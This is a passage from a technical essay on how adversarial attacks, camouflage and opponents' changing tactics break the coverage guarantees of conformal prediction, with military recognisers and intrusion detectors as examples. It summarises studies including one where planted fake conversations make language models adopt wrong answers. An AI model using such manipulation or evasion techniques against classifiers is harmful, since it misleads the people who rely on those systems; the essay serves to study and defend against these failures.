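G usually differs from case to case. If it never exceeds some maximum, and the density of clean scores just below the threshold is at most L, then coverage falls by at most L times that maximum. In the example, the average density between 0.40 and 0.70 is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.2. If scores are spread evenly over that range, a rise of 0.05 lowers coverage by about six percentage points.

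A very accurate classifier can easily lose coverage. Suppose it gives the true label a probability of at least 0.98 on 90% of clean images, so the threshold is 0.02. An attack that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 leaves the classifier's first choice correct, but it raises the score from 0.01 to 0.10, so the true label drops out of the prediction set.

### What the attacker needs to know

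Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to the model and has to build a substitute, hoping that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the original.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested attacks at several levels of knowledge between these extremes. Their target was a simple network that correctly classified 73% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

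| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten points. Blurring the black-box attacker's training images, to imitate an opponent with a different sensor, raised it by another two. The team also considered training several models on separate parts of the data, using one, and replacing it if an opponent steals it. This turns a white-box attack into a black-box one, but each model learns from less data, and the team judged that this usually does more harm than good.

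These figures measure accuracy, so they do not show how much coverage a conformal system would lose.

Li's own identity implies that an attacker who already raises every score as far as possible gains nothing from knowing the threshold. Knowing it would mainly save effort, by showing which cases need only a small increase in score. Li nevertheless suggests that an attacker who targets the threshold could do more damage than those in the experiments.

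### Measured losses

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) reported an early measurement in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. They calibrated a standard image network for 90% coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images. Coverage met that target on clean test images but was about 30% on attacked ones.

The changes to the images were tiny. Gendler and colleagues measured each change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier work considered lengths such as 0.125 on these images, while attack specialists commonly allow 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.125 spread evenly across them alters each value by just over half a step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

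Li's experiments on network intrusion are more detailed, and they show that a simple attack can work. Li adapted a language model, LLaMA3-8B, on three public datasets to read a summary of each flow (an exchange of data between two machines) and sort it into one of five classes, such as normal traffic or a type of attack. The sender controls some of the features in the summary, such as the number of packets sent. Li changed these at random by up to 0.15 or 0.30 in normalised units, using no knowledge of the model, then adjusted related features to keep the summary consistent.

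The table gives coverage at a nominal 95%, averaged over three samples of 300 calibration and 300 test flows.

| Dataset | Largest change | Calibrated on clean traffic | Clean traffic, reweighted | Calibrated on altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.30 | 83.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.30 | 36.1% | 35.3% | 96.8% |
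| RT-IoT2022 | 0.15 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.30 | 8.0% | 50.9% | 94.2% |

Doubling the size of the change had little effect, but results differed greatly between datasets. On HIKARI-2021, the true class was always among the model's top two choices, even after the change. On RT-IoT2022, the true class was the model's first choice only about 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing among five equally common classes.

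Reweighting recovered part of the loss on HIKARI-2021 and none on CIC-IDS-2018. On RT-IoT2022, the 50.9% average comes from three very different results (16%, 73% and 64%). Li attributes the failure to a lack of overlap between clean and altered traffic, which gives a few calibration flows almost all the weight.

Li repeated the experiment with two other language models and with XGBoost, which combines decision trees, and found the same pattern on each dataset. Li concludes that the altered traffic causes the pattern, rather than any one model. The altered features may no longer reveal the class. In that case, p(y | x) has changed, and even perfect weights would not restore the guarantee.

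Li also tested an attacker who knew the true class, could query the model's scores, and had 20 tries per flow. On RT-IoT2022, with the threshold set on clean traffic, coverage fell from about 95% to between 0% and 0.6% for all three language models, whose accuracy had been above 99%. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three, the sets under attack still held 0.8 labels on average, almost all of them wrong. Random changes had already reduced coverage to 9%, so most of the drop on this dataset required no access to the model.

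These experiments are not fully realistic. Li altered rows in a table of features and does not claim that real packets could produce every altered row. A real intruder would also rarely see the detector's scores. But the tests may understate the danger, because Li did not try attacks that use the model's internal parameters. Sampling error cannot explain losses of 50 points or more, even though the samples are small.

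### Calibrating on attacked data

The last column of Li's table shows the most direct remedy, which is for the developer to alter the calibration data in the same way as the attacker alters the field data. The two are then exchangeable again, so the guarantee holds. The usual proof still applies because adding independent random changes of the same kind to every case preserves exchangeability.

Raising the threshold can make the prediction sets much larger. On HIKARI-2021, the sets still held little more than one label on average, but on CIC-IDS-2018 they held 4.2 to 4.5 of the five possible labels. A higher threshold includes the true label again but doesn't correct the classifier's ranking, so it also includes many wrong labels.

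Li also found that coverage remained uneven between classes, falling as low as 48% for some rare classes on HIKARI-2021 and 60% on CIC-IDS-2018, although overall coverage was close to 95%. These classes were types of attack (exploitation and credential access), and an intruder can choose which type to use. More calibration data did not help. Separate thresholds for each class, again calibrated on altered traffic, raised the worst class's coverage to 98% and 94% respectively. The prediction sets grew on HIKARI-2021 but hardly at all on CIC-IDS-2018, where they already contained nearly every class.

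Liu and colleagues found the same problem with images. They altered both calibration and test images with a standard white-box attack that may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Coverage stayed near its 90% target, but for networks trained in the usual way, the prediction sets contained almost all 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and almost all 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same networks' sets averaged only 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

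If the attack pushes the true label's probability below 0.001 in more than a tenth of the calibration images, the threshold has to rise above 0.999. Nearly any label with a probability of at least 0.001 then enters the set.

Adversarial training reduces the problem. The developer attacks the training images too, so the network learns to classify attacked images correctly. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers this way, the prediction sets averaged 2.5 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 on CIFAR-100, with coverage of 92–93%. On CUB200, a dataset of images of 200 bird species, the sets averaged 17.8 labels. Two more advanced training methods made the classifier's first choice correct more often on some datasets but frequently enlarged the sets. One of them raised the average on CUB200 to 25.

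All of this assumes that the developer knows the attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits both their work and that of Gendler and colleagues. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines what happens if the developer guesses the attack's strength wrongly. Strength here is the most the attack can change each colour value, in steps out of 255. The table shows results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, calibrated for 90% coverage against attacks of strength 8.

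| Strength in training | Coverage at test strength 2 | At strength 8 | At strength 14 | Labels per set at strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

In the first two rows, coverage falls gradually as the test attack grows stronger, as Qian and Xing's theory predicts. A developer who is unsure of the attack's strength can therefore calibrate at one strength and accept small changes in coverage at nearby strengths. Without adversarial training, calibration at strength 8 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for test attacks of strength 4 to 10. Calibration at strength 16 did the same for strengths 13 to 18. But these prediction sets contained about eight of the ten labels.

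The last two rows look much better at strength 8, where the prediction sets contain one or two labels. But if a developer prepares for a strong attack and faces a weak one, coverage drops by 20 points to about 70%.

Qian and Xing probably got 90% coverage with only 1.1 labels per set more because the test was weak than because the classifier was strong. They used the same quick, one-step attack in training, calibration and testing, and networks trained this way sometimes learn to recognise traces of the attack instead of resisting perturbations in general. Results from Liu and colleagues support this explanation. Against a more thorough attack of strength 8, their adversarially trained network was right only 48% of the time and needed 2.5 labels per set.

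Li's experiments show the more familiar danger, an attack stronger than the one used in calibration. After calibration on randomly altered traffic from CIC-IDS-2018, coverage was close to 95% against random changes, but an attacker who queried the scores reduced it to 87–88% for LLaMA3-8B and 76–79% for Qwen3-8B. With a threshold calibrated on clean traffic, coverage against this attacker was far lower, about 29% for Qwen3-8B at the smaller size of change. Calibrating on a weaker attack therefore helped a lot but did not restore the guarantee.

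An attacker who instead developed the attack on a substitute model caused almost no loss of coverage after this recalibration, even though the attack made 66–72% of the classifier's correct predictions wrong. The true class was no longer ranked first, but it usually stayed in the large prediction set. Coverage near 95% in such a test is therefore no evidence of safety against better-informed attackers.

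### Raising the threshold for any attack up to a given size

A developer can also prepare for every attack up to a certain size without knowing how the attacker will choose it. Gendler and colleagues showed that if no permitted change can raise any score by more than M, the developer can add M to the threshold. Every label that the original threshold would have admitted for the clean image then also enters the set for the altered one, so coverage stays at or above the nominal level.

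With the numbers from the first example, this remedy would raise the threshold from 0.70 to 1.00, and every set would be useless because it would contain every label. The method is useful only if the scores change slowly as the image changes.

Gendler and colleagues get such scores by adding random noise to many copies of the image, averaging the scores, and converting the average to the scale of a standard normal distribution. On that scale, a change to the image of length δ can raise the score by at most δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is twice δ, they raise the threshold by 0.5 to compensate. Converted back to the scale of the average score, a threshold of 0.70 becomes about 0.85, so a label needs an average probability of about 0.15 instead of 0.30 to be included. This makes the prediction sets larger, but they need not contain every label.

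Smoothing takes a lot of computing, which is a problem for a small satellite or drone. According to Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, early versions needed 10,000 noisy copies of each input to give acceptably small sets, and a later one needed about 200. Their own method needs one. It adds noise once to each calibration and test image and asks for a higher nominal coverage. For an attack of length r,

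guaranteed coverage under attack = Φ(Φ⁻¹(nominal coverage) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the developer has to calibrate for about 96.3% to guarantee 90%. That requires at least 26 calibration images, so the 19-image set from the earlier example would be too small.

Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that a large image model on a data-centre processor takes 33 seconds to process 1,000 images with one copy of each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies of each. The single-copy method's guarantee is an average over the noise, so an attacker could break it if the device reused the same noise and the attacker knew what that noise was. The device therefore has to draw fresh noise for each image.

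In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) build networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does, which gives M directly, without adding noise. On ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target, their sets held 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and had 97.4% coverage. An older smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took several hundred times as long.

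Even 111 labels is a long list, and it protects only against changes of length 0.02. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change one value in one pixel by five steps out of 255. Smoothing can handle larger changes, but when Liu and colleagues attacked the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues with changes of length 0.5, it maintained coverage only with sets that contained nearly every class.

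A developer may prefer to keep the small prediction sets and work out how far an attack could lower coverage. In the first example, 55% of clean scores lie at or below 0.40, so coverage under any attack that raises scores by at most 0.30 is at least 55%. Gendler and colleagues proposed estimating this figure from the calibration scores. Massena and colleagues found an error in the proof, which in effect uses the same data both to set the threshold and to judge it. Their correction uses separate labelled data and gives a lower limit on coverage that holds for all sizes of attack at once, with a chosen confidence. For this data they used 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 35,000 for ImageNet, far more than a developer is likely to have of an opponent's vehicles.

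These guarantees don't cover changes larger than r. The developer chooses r, but an opponent doesn't have to stay within it, and an army can make large changes to a vehicle. Suppose a painted patch covers only 10 by 10 pixels in the image and changes each colour value there by half its range. The length of that change is about 8.7, or 35 times the 0.25 in the calculation above.

### Using only what the attacker cannot reach

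Li proved an exact guarantee for detectors that use only features the attacker cannot alter. Changes of any size to the input are then harmless, but such features are hard to find.

Removing only the features that the attacker sets directly is not quite enough, because others depend on them. A packet rate, for example, changes when the packet count does. Li therefore altered the controllable features at random and also removed any others that changed. On RT-IoT2022 this left five features, mostly describing the replies from the other machine. In 180 attempts across three language models, the score-querying attacker never changed the detector's input. When Li removed only the directly controlled features, the same attack still lowered coverage by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

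Using only these features lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points, to 86%–92%, and increased the average set size to between 1.1 and 1.4 labels. Both changes are modest, given that the attack otherwise reduces coverage to almost nothing.

The guarantee depends on the list of safe features being correct. One of the five is flow duration, but Li elsewhere names durations among the features an attacker can influence. If an intruder can keep a connection open longer, the proof no longer applies to this detector. Random probing can also miss a dependence that appears only under changes that were not tested.

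### From altered files to real targets

The experiments so far changed data after a sensor had recorded it. Zhang and colleagues assume that a military opponent usually cannot do this. To alter pixels, it would have to break into the network that carries the images, and an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. The opponent must therefore change the object itself, with paint, stickers or reflectors, and the change must still mislead the classifier after the sensor records it.

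*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, by Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), shows how much an attack can depend on knowing the classifier. The team, mostly from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, designed patterns to make a classifier label a frigate as a civilian ship, and laid them digitally over part of the hull in six photographs. As a check, they first covered the same area with a checkerboard or pieces of cruise ships, and every classifier still identified the frigates with high confidence.

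One pattern fooled the classifier it was designed against in five of the six photographs. It fooled a deeper network trained on the same images only once, and it never fooled three networks trained on a larger collection of ship images. The pattern transferred much less well than the attacks in RAND's CIFAR-10 test, where an attacker without any knowledge did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge. But with only six photographs, even a pattern that fails every time could have a true success rate as high as 46%, at 95% confidence.

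Another pattern, designed against four networks at once, made each of them classify at least two of the six frigates as civilian. Løkken and colleagues aimed to reduce the networks' confidence that a frigate was military to below 25%, which need not fool all of them completely. Lower confidence may be enough to make a conformal system exclude the correct label. These networks made at most three errors on 191 test images, so a threshold for 90% coverage would probably be low, and the set could exclude "military" even when it was still the more likely label.

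Such patterns may also reveal the vehicle. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* describes a test by Van Etten at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies. Van Etten laid ten published patches over satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 test images, the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed patches and false alarms. A patch that hides an aircraft from one program could therefore help an analyst find it with another.

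However, the detector looked for the same ten patches it had trained on, and Van Etten had added these digitally too. The result shows only that known patches are easy to find. Van Etten leaves open whether someone could design a patch that both fools the classifier and escapes such a detector.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. They consider such attacks hard to design and carry out, and expect combining sensors to reduce the risk further, since a pattern that fools a camera may not affect a radar. This is only partly reassuring for coverage, because the cheaper methods they expect opponents to prefer, such as ordinary concealment, can also raise the true label's score.

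Signals may be easier to manipulate than pictures. The opponent controls the transmitter, so it can shape the signal directly, while a pattern painted on a tank has to work across distances and viewing angles. The altered signal must still do its job, such as finding a target or carrying a message, and it reaches the sensor mixed with noise. Even with these limits, the altered files in these experiments resemble an altered radio or radar signal more than they resemble a painted tank.

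## What if the opponent keeps reacting to the system?

Recalibrating after the opponent changes tactics may only prompt it to change them again. Suppose a recogniser finds tanks under trees and the opponent loses several. It moves the rest into barns, coverage falls, and the developer recalibrates on images of barns. Strikes on barns follow, and the opponent tries something else. This is performative shift, in which deploying a model changes the data it then receives.

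After a one-off shift, the new distribution stays the same while the developer collects labels. In a performative shift, the distribution depends on the threshold, so each recalibration can make the data it used obsolete. The opponent doesn't have to know the threshold, because it can react to which vehicles get hit. Some wartime shifts don't depend on the threshold. Russia switched to jet-powered drones because of interceptors, so for a recogniser that was an ordinary shift.

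### When the loop settles and when it cycles

In an invented example, a higher threshold prompts the opponent to use better camouflage. After the opponent responds, the 90th percentile of the true-label scores is 0.30 + 0.5 × threshold, and the developer sets the next threshold to that percentile. Starting from 0.40, the threshold rises to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, and approaches an equilibrium at 0.60, where it equals the percentile and coverage is 90%. Until then, the threshold is slightly too low for the current data.

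The loop settles because each change in the threshold moves the percentile by only half as much. If the percentile moved more than the threshold, the gap would grow every round.

The loop can also cycle. Suppose nets hide tanks but slow them down. When the threshold is low, the prediction sets are small and analysts act on them quickly, so the opponent puts up nets and coverage falls to 60%. The developer recalibrates, and the sets become too large to act on. The opponent then removes the nets to move faster, which raises coverage to 99%, and the next recalibration lowers the threshold again. If both phases last equally long, coverage averages about 80%, but it is 60% whenever the opponent is hiding.

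Even if the loop settles, the prediction sets may not help an analyst, because the opponent could settle on camouflage so good that the only valid sets contain every label.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies the loop with simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths. Each vehicle predicts where the others will go, and a conformal threshold determines how much room it leaves around them. Leaving more room changes how the others drive, which changes the prediction errors. Binny and Dixit therefore deploy a threshold, record new trajectories, recalibrate, blend the new threshold with the old one, and repeat until the threshold barely changes.

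They prove that this process converges to a single equilibrium if the product of two constants is below 1, a condition like the one in the example. The first constant limits how much the threshold can change when the distribution changes, and the second limits how much the distribution can change when the threshold does.

With three vehicles and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, a single calibration missed 40.4% of positions. Four rounds of recalibration brought this down to 11.0%, or 7.1% if the predictor was also retrained each time. Even with retraining, the miss rate was above the tolerated 10% in the first three rounds, at 71%, 27% and 12%. With two vehicles and a tolerated rate of 15%, a single calibration missed only 0.3% of positions, but it made the vehicles so cautious that they sometimes blocked each other.

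The three-vehicle loop without retraining did not really settle. When Binny and Dixit ran it past their stopping rule, the thresholds began to oscillate, especially if the old threshold had little weight in the blend.

A hostile opponent is unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. The simulated vehicles' only objective is to reach their goals without a collision, and the theorem requires them to respond gradually to small changes. An army may instead do nothing for weeks and then move everything into civilian vehicles. The simulation also provided 250 fully recorded trajectories per round, but an opponent has good reason to hide what its vehicles are doing.

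Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that Binny and Dixit prove convergence but not coverage after each update. Their method, developed for teams of cooperating robots, provides that coverage by calculating the most an update could raise the scores and adding this amount to the threshold. The calculation relies on knowing how the robots move and communicate, and nobody has comparable knowledge of an opponent.

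### Preparing for a list of responses

A developer can also try to anticipate the responses. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) starts from a list of ways people might alter their inputs. For each calibration case, the developer applies every alteration on the list and keeps the true label's highest score. The developer then sets the threshold at the usual rank among these worst-case scores.

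If the original cases are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the true label with at least the nominal probability, whichever listed alteration the person chooses. The proof is the ordinary rank argument applied to the worst-case scores. This guarantee resembles the one against small perturbations, but the listed alterations can be large.

To build the list, Csillag and colleagues assume that people weigh the benefit of misleading the model against the cost of altering their data. One version simulates a person repeatedly trying several small changes and keeping the best. The developer chooses how many steps to simulate.

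The table shows results for three datasets at a 90% coverage target, using the search version of the alterations and an ordinary decision-tree model. Coverage here is the share of cases in which the true label stays in the prediction set under every alteration tested.

| Task | Standard method | Strategic method | Added labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which students drop out | 49% | 92% | 1.40 |
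| Detecting spam | 29% | 87% | 0.77 |
| Predicting whether online shopping produces revenue | 47% | 88% | 0.13 |

With the other version of the alterations, the standard method's coverage for spam fell to 15%. The strategic method restored it to 91% but added 1.06 labels per set. There are only two labels, so most sets probably contained both "spam" and "not spam". A model retrained on altered data needed only 0.38 extra labels per set.

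A military opponent fits parts of this framework. A developer can safely assume that it wants "tank" left out of the set, though its exact aims may be secret. Its costs and options are harder to guess. Csillag and colleagues found that people who searched for longer than the developer anticipated could defeat the method, unless the list already included a long enough search. Under their theory, coverage can fall short by as much as the total variation distance between the real alteration and the nearest one on the list. If the alterations are deterministic, even a slight mismatch makes this distance 1, and the theory no longer guarantees any coverage.

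The method also assumes that the inputs change but the true label does not. This may hold if an opponent covers its tanks with nets, but not if it also sends more rocket launchers. The list cannot include a wartime reserve mode that the developer does not know about.

### Calibrating for the equilibrium

If the loop does settle, guarding against every possible response may make the prediction sets larger than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) aim for coverage only at the equilibrium, where retraining a model on the data its deployment produces gives the same model again.

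The results depend on a number L, which measures how much the data change when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the total variation distance between the data they produce is at most L × d. L therefore depends partly on how the developer measures the distance between models.

If L is below 1, the developer can approach the equilibrium by retraining repeatedly, then calibrate on fresh data. If the final model is still a distance ε from the equilibrium, coverage is at least the nominal coverage minus L × ε. For a 90% target with L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, coverage is at least 85%.

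The feedback also magnifies errors. A small difference δ in how people respond can move the equilibrium by δ/(1 − L), so the developer needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback to reach the same accuracy. This is four times at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. In simulations with L up to 0.7, the data requirement followed this pattern closely. The fitted formula gives about 200 samples without feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7.

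If L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both coverage and useful prediction sets in every such environment. The proof compares two hypothetical worlds with labels 0 and 1. In the first, label 1 is always slightly more common than the deployed model predicts, and in the second it is always slightly less common. Retraining therefore pushes the prediction towards 1 in the first world and towards 0 in the second. If the discrepancy is small enough, the developer can't tell from the available data which world they are in, so the only safe set contains both labels. However much data the developer has, some discrepancy is small enough to have this effect.

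An environment with a high L is not necessarily hopeless, but Mahrous and Di Pietro show that L rises as manipulation gets easier, and moving a tank into a barn takes little effort.

Another test used real credit data and simulated manipulation by applicants. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90%, but with wider intervals.

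The assumptions again fit a hostile opponent poorly. They require the data to depend only on the current model, which rules out an opponent that learns from earlier rounds or saves a tactic for later. They also require the developer to receive independent, correctly labelled samples after each deployment. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L in pilot deployments, but an opponent could hold back its reaction until the full deployment. If L is too high, they advise limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions. For a recogniser, this might mean acting on fewer of its detections, which would reduce its military value.

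### When the input stays the same

An opponent can sometimes lower coverage without changing the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The models often gave that answer too, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

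Reweighting the calibration cases by their inputs cannot correct this. Each question is exactly as likely as before, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays the same. The developer could count the conversation as part of the input, which would make this a covariate shift. But the attacker writes the conversation and can change it once the developer has estimated the weights, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

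Hu and Su also looked at questions on which the models were uncertain but their prediction sets usually contained the right answer. For a combination of four models, the attack lowered coverage on these questions from 87% to 47%, while average coverage was still 76%. An attacker can find such questions without knowing the correct answers. When Hu and Su attacked only the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

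Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when its set has one option would then act on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack. The developer would also need to know which kind of pressure to expect.

A vehicle recogniser could have the same weakness if it combined images with reports from other sensors or analysts. The opponent could plant false reports without changing the vehicle or its image.

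### Six-week tactics and four-week labels

If the opponent keeps changing, average coverage depends on how quickly the developer can recalibrate. Suppose the opponent changes tactics every six weeks, roughly as fast as some wartime adaptations on record. Each change lowers coverage from 90% to 60%, and the developer needs four weeks to collect labels and recalibrate. In each cycle the threshold is out of date for four weeks and current for two, so average coverage is

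(4 × 60% + 2 × 90%) / 6 = 70%.

| Time to recalibrate | Weeks with a current threshold, out of six | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | 85% |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 80% |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 70% |
| 6 weeks or more | 0 | 60% |

If labels take six weeks or more, the threshold is never current. Every recalibration fits a tactic that the opponent has already abandoned.

Recalibrating faster helps less if it also makes the opponent react sooner. Suppose the opponent changes tactics two weeks after each recalibration, instead of every six weeks. If recalibration takes four weeks, average coverage is still 70%. Cutting recalibration to one week raises average coverage to 80% instead of 85%, because the opponent now changes tactics every three weeks.

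These averages count every week equally, but an opponent might save a new tactic for an offensive. If 90% of its vehicles appear in the first four weeks of each six-week cycle, coverage per vehicle is only 63%.

### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method that does not require the opponent to settle down or behave in any particular way. It changes the threshold a little after every labelled case. Let αₜ be the error rate used to set the threshold for case t, and let errₜ be 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 if it does not. Then

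αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which raises the threshold, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level when 10% of sets miss.

If αₜ falls below 0, the system returns every label and cannot miss. If αₜ rises above 1, the system returns an empty set, which always misses. These two rules keep αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then shows that after T labelled cases

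|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The bound on the coverage error tends to zero as T grows, so coverage approaches its nominal level on any sequence. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the result holds even if the opponent knows the threshold and chooses each case in response to it.

In a test on stock prices, Gibbs and Candès presented results for four stocks for which a fixed error rate had clearly failed. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, and its deviations were about the size expected from chance. This held even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

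The guarantee is loose over short periods. With γ = 0.005, a 90% target, α₁ = 0.10 and 1,000 labelled cases, the bound is 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points. With these settings, the 18 points is the limit on coverage that is too high. The same proof shows that coverage over the first 1,000 cases can be at most 2.1 points too low.

The opponent can cause a longer run of misses after a quiet period. Suppose it shows only easily recognised vehicles for 1,000 cases and the system never misses. αₜ rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and with the 19 calibration images from the earlier example, the threshold falls from 0.72 to 0.12. If the opponent then switches to well-hidden vehicles, the system can miss 134 in a row before αₜ drops below 0 and the system starts returning every label. Without the quiet period, it could miss 23 in a row.

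Coverage over all 1,134 cases is 88%, close to the target, although it was zero during the attack. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, also warn that severe undercoverage after a shift may hardly affect the overall average. An opponent can choose when the misses occur, and 134 missed vehicles on the first day of an offensive matter more than 134 spread over a quiet year.

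A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the threshold less stable. If the opponent hides its vehicles so well that every set misses them unless it contains all the labels, no step size keeps the sets useful. The system then reaches 90% coverage by returning every label 90% of the time and missing the vehicle the other 10%.

### Late, few and selected labels

Gibbs and Candès assume that the true label arrives after every prediction. In war, the label may take weeks to arrive, or may never arrive. Haun bombed the Kosovo barn in 1999 and didn't learn what had been in it until 2010.

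The effect of a delay depends on how the system handles it. El Halabi and Brandt study a version that splits the cases into separate sequences, one for each step of delay, and updates each sequence on its own. The bound then grows roughly in proportion to the delay. If labels arrive ten cases late, the bound guarantees nothing after 1,000 cases and takes 10,000 cases to return to 18 points.

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) analyses a version that keeps a single threshold and updates it whenever a label arrives. Over T cases, a delay of up to d cases then adds only (d + 1)/T to the bound, or about one percentage point when d is 10 and T is 1,000. But if a recogniser processes 50 vehicles a day and labels take four weeks, d is 1,400, and the added term falls to one percentage point only after about 140,000 cases, or almost eight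 years.

Missing labels are a separate problem. Early researchers in conformal prediction called people who supply labels late "slow teachers" and those who label only some cases "lazy teachers". *Hedging predictions in machine learning* reports that certain conformal predictors remain valid with such teachers, for example if they label every tenth case. This works because the rule for choosing which cases to label doesn't depend on what the cases show.

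In war, labels usually come from targets that someone struck or inspected. Suppose a recogniser processes 1,000 vehicles, and its own side strikes and identifies the 200 it recognised most confidently. If coverage is 95% for those 200 and 50% for the other 800, true coverage is 59%, but coverage measured on the labelled cases is 95%. Adaptive conformal inference with a target miss rate of 10% would then lower the threshold because the observed miss rate is only 5%, reducing true coverage further.

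Late labels can be biased in the same way. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a related guarantee still holds when labels are delayed, if the delay is unrelated to whether the prediction was right. That condition may not hold in battle, because a burning tank is easy to identify the same day, while a tank that the system mistook for a truck may drive away before anyone checks it.

Random selection can correct this bias. When there are too many pending cases to follow them all, Wang and Simeone randomly choose which to follow and weight each label to make up for the missing ones. If a case had a one-in-five chance of yielding a label, its label counts five times. Nobody knows this chance for a struck vehicle, and it may be zero for a vehicle that the system overlooked.

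*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels for the predictions the system actually uses. At random moments, the system requests the true label instead of making a prediction, and it learns only from those cases. It would do this for about 10% of 1,000 cases, or about 1% of a million. A military operator could similarly send a drone to inspect randomly chosen vehicles, including ones that look harmless, but this would use up scarce drones. The guarantee also assumes that the opponent fixed the whole sequence of cases in advance, so it doesn't cover an opponent who changes tactics after seeing what the system does.

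## Can operators see that coverage has fallen?

Operators can't calculate coverage without true labels, which they don't have in the field. They can still see the images, the score of every possible label and the prediction sets, and several methods try to infer a loss of coverage from these.

No method can detect every fall in coverage without labels. Suppose a recogniser returns the set "tank" for 100 images one week, and 95 of them show tanks. The next week the opponent replaces 35 of those tanks with decoys that look the same to the sensor. Coverage falls from 95% to 60%, but the images, scores and sets don't change, so anything calculated from them stays the same. A check without labels therefore needs an assumption about how images relate to labels, and an opponent can try to make that assumption false.

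### Set size as an alarm

The simplest check for operators is the size of the prediction sets. When images are unfamiliar, a classifier should spread its probability over more labels, so more labels should pass the threshold.

This often fails. Kasa and Taylor recorded both coverage and set size when they tested classifiers on variants of ImageNet. The table shows their results for ViT-B, the newer of the two networks discussed earlier, at a 90% coverage target.

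| Test images | Coverage, simple score | Labels per set | Coverage, cumulative score | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 90.0% | 1.19 | 90.0% | 4.64 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.5% | 1.22 | 87.7% | 9.10 |
| ImageNet-R | 58.1% | 0.95 | 83.6% | 27.47 |
| ImageNet-A | 48.6% | 1.20 | 80.3% | 16.39 |

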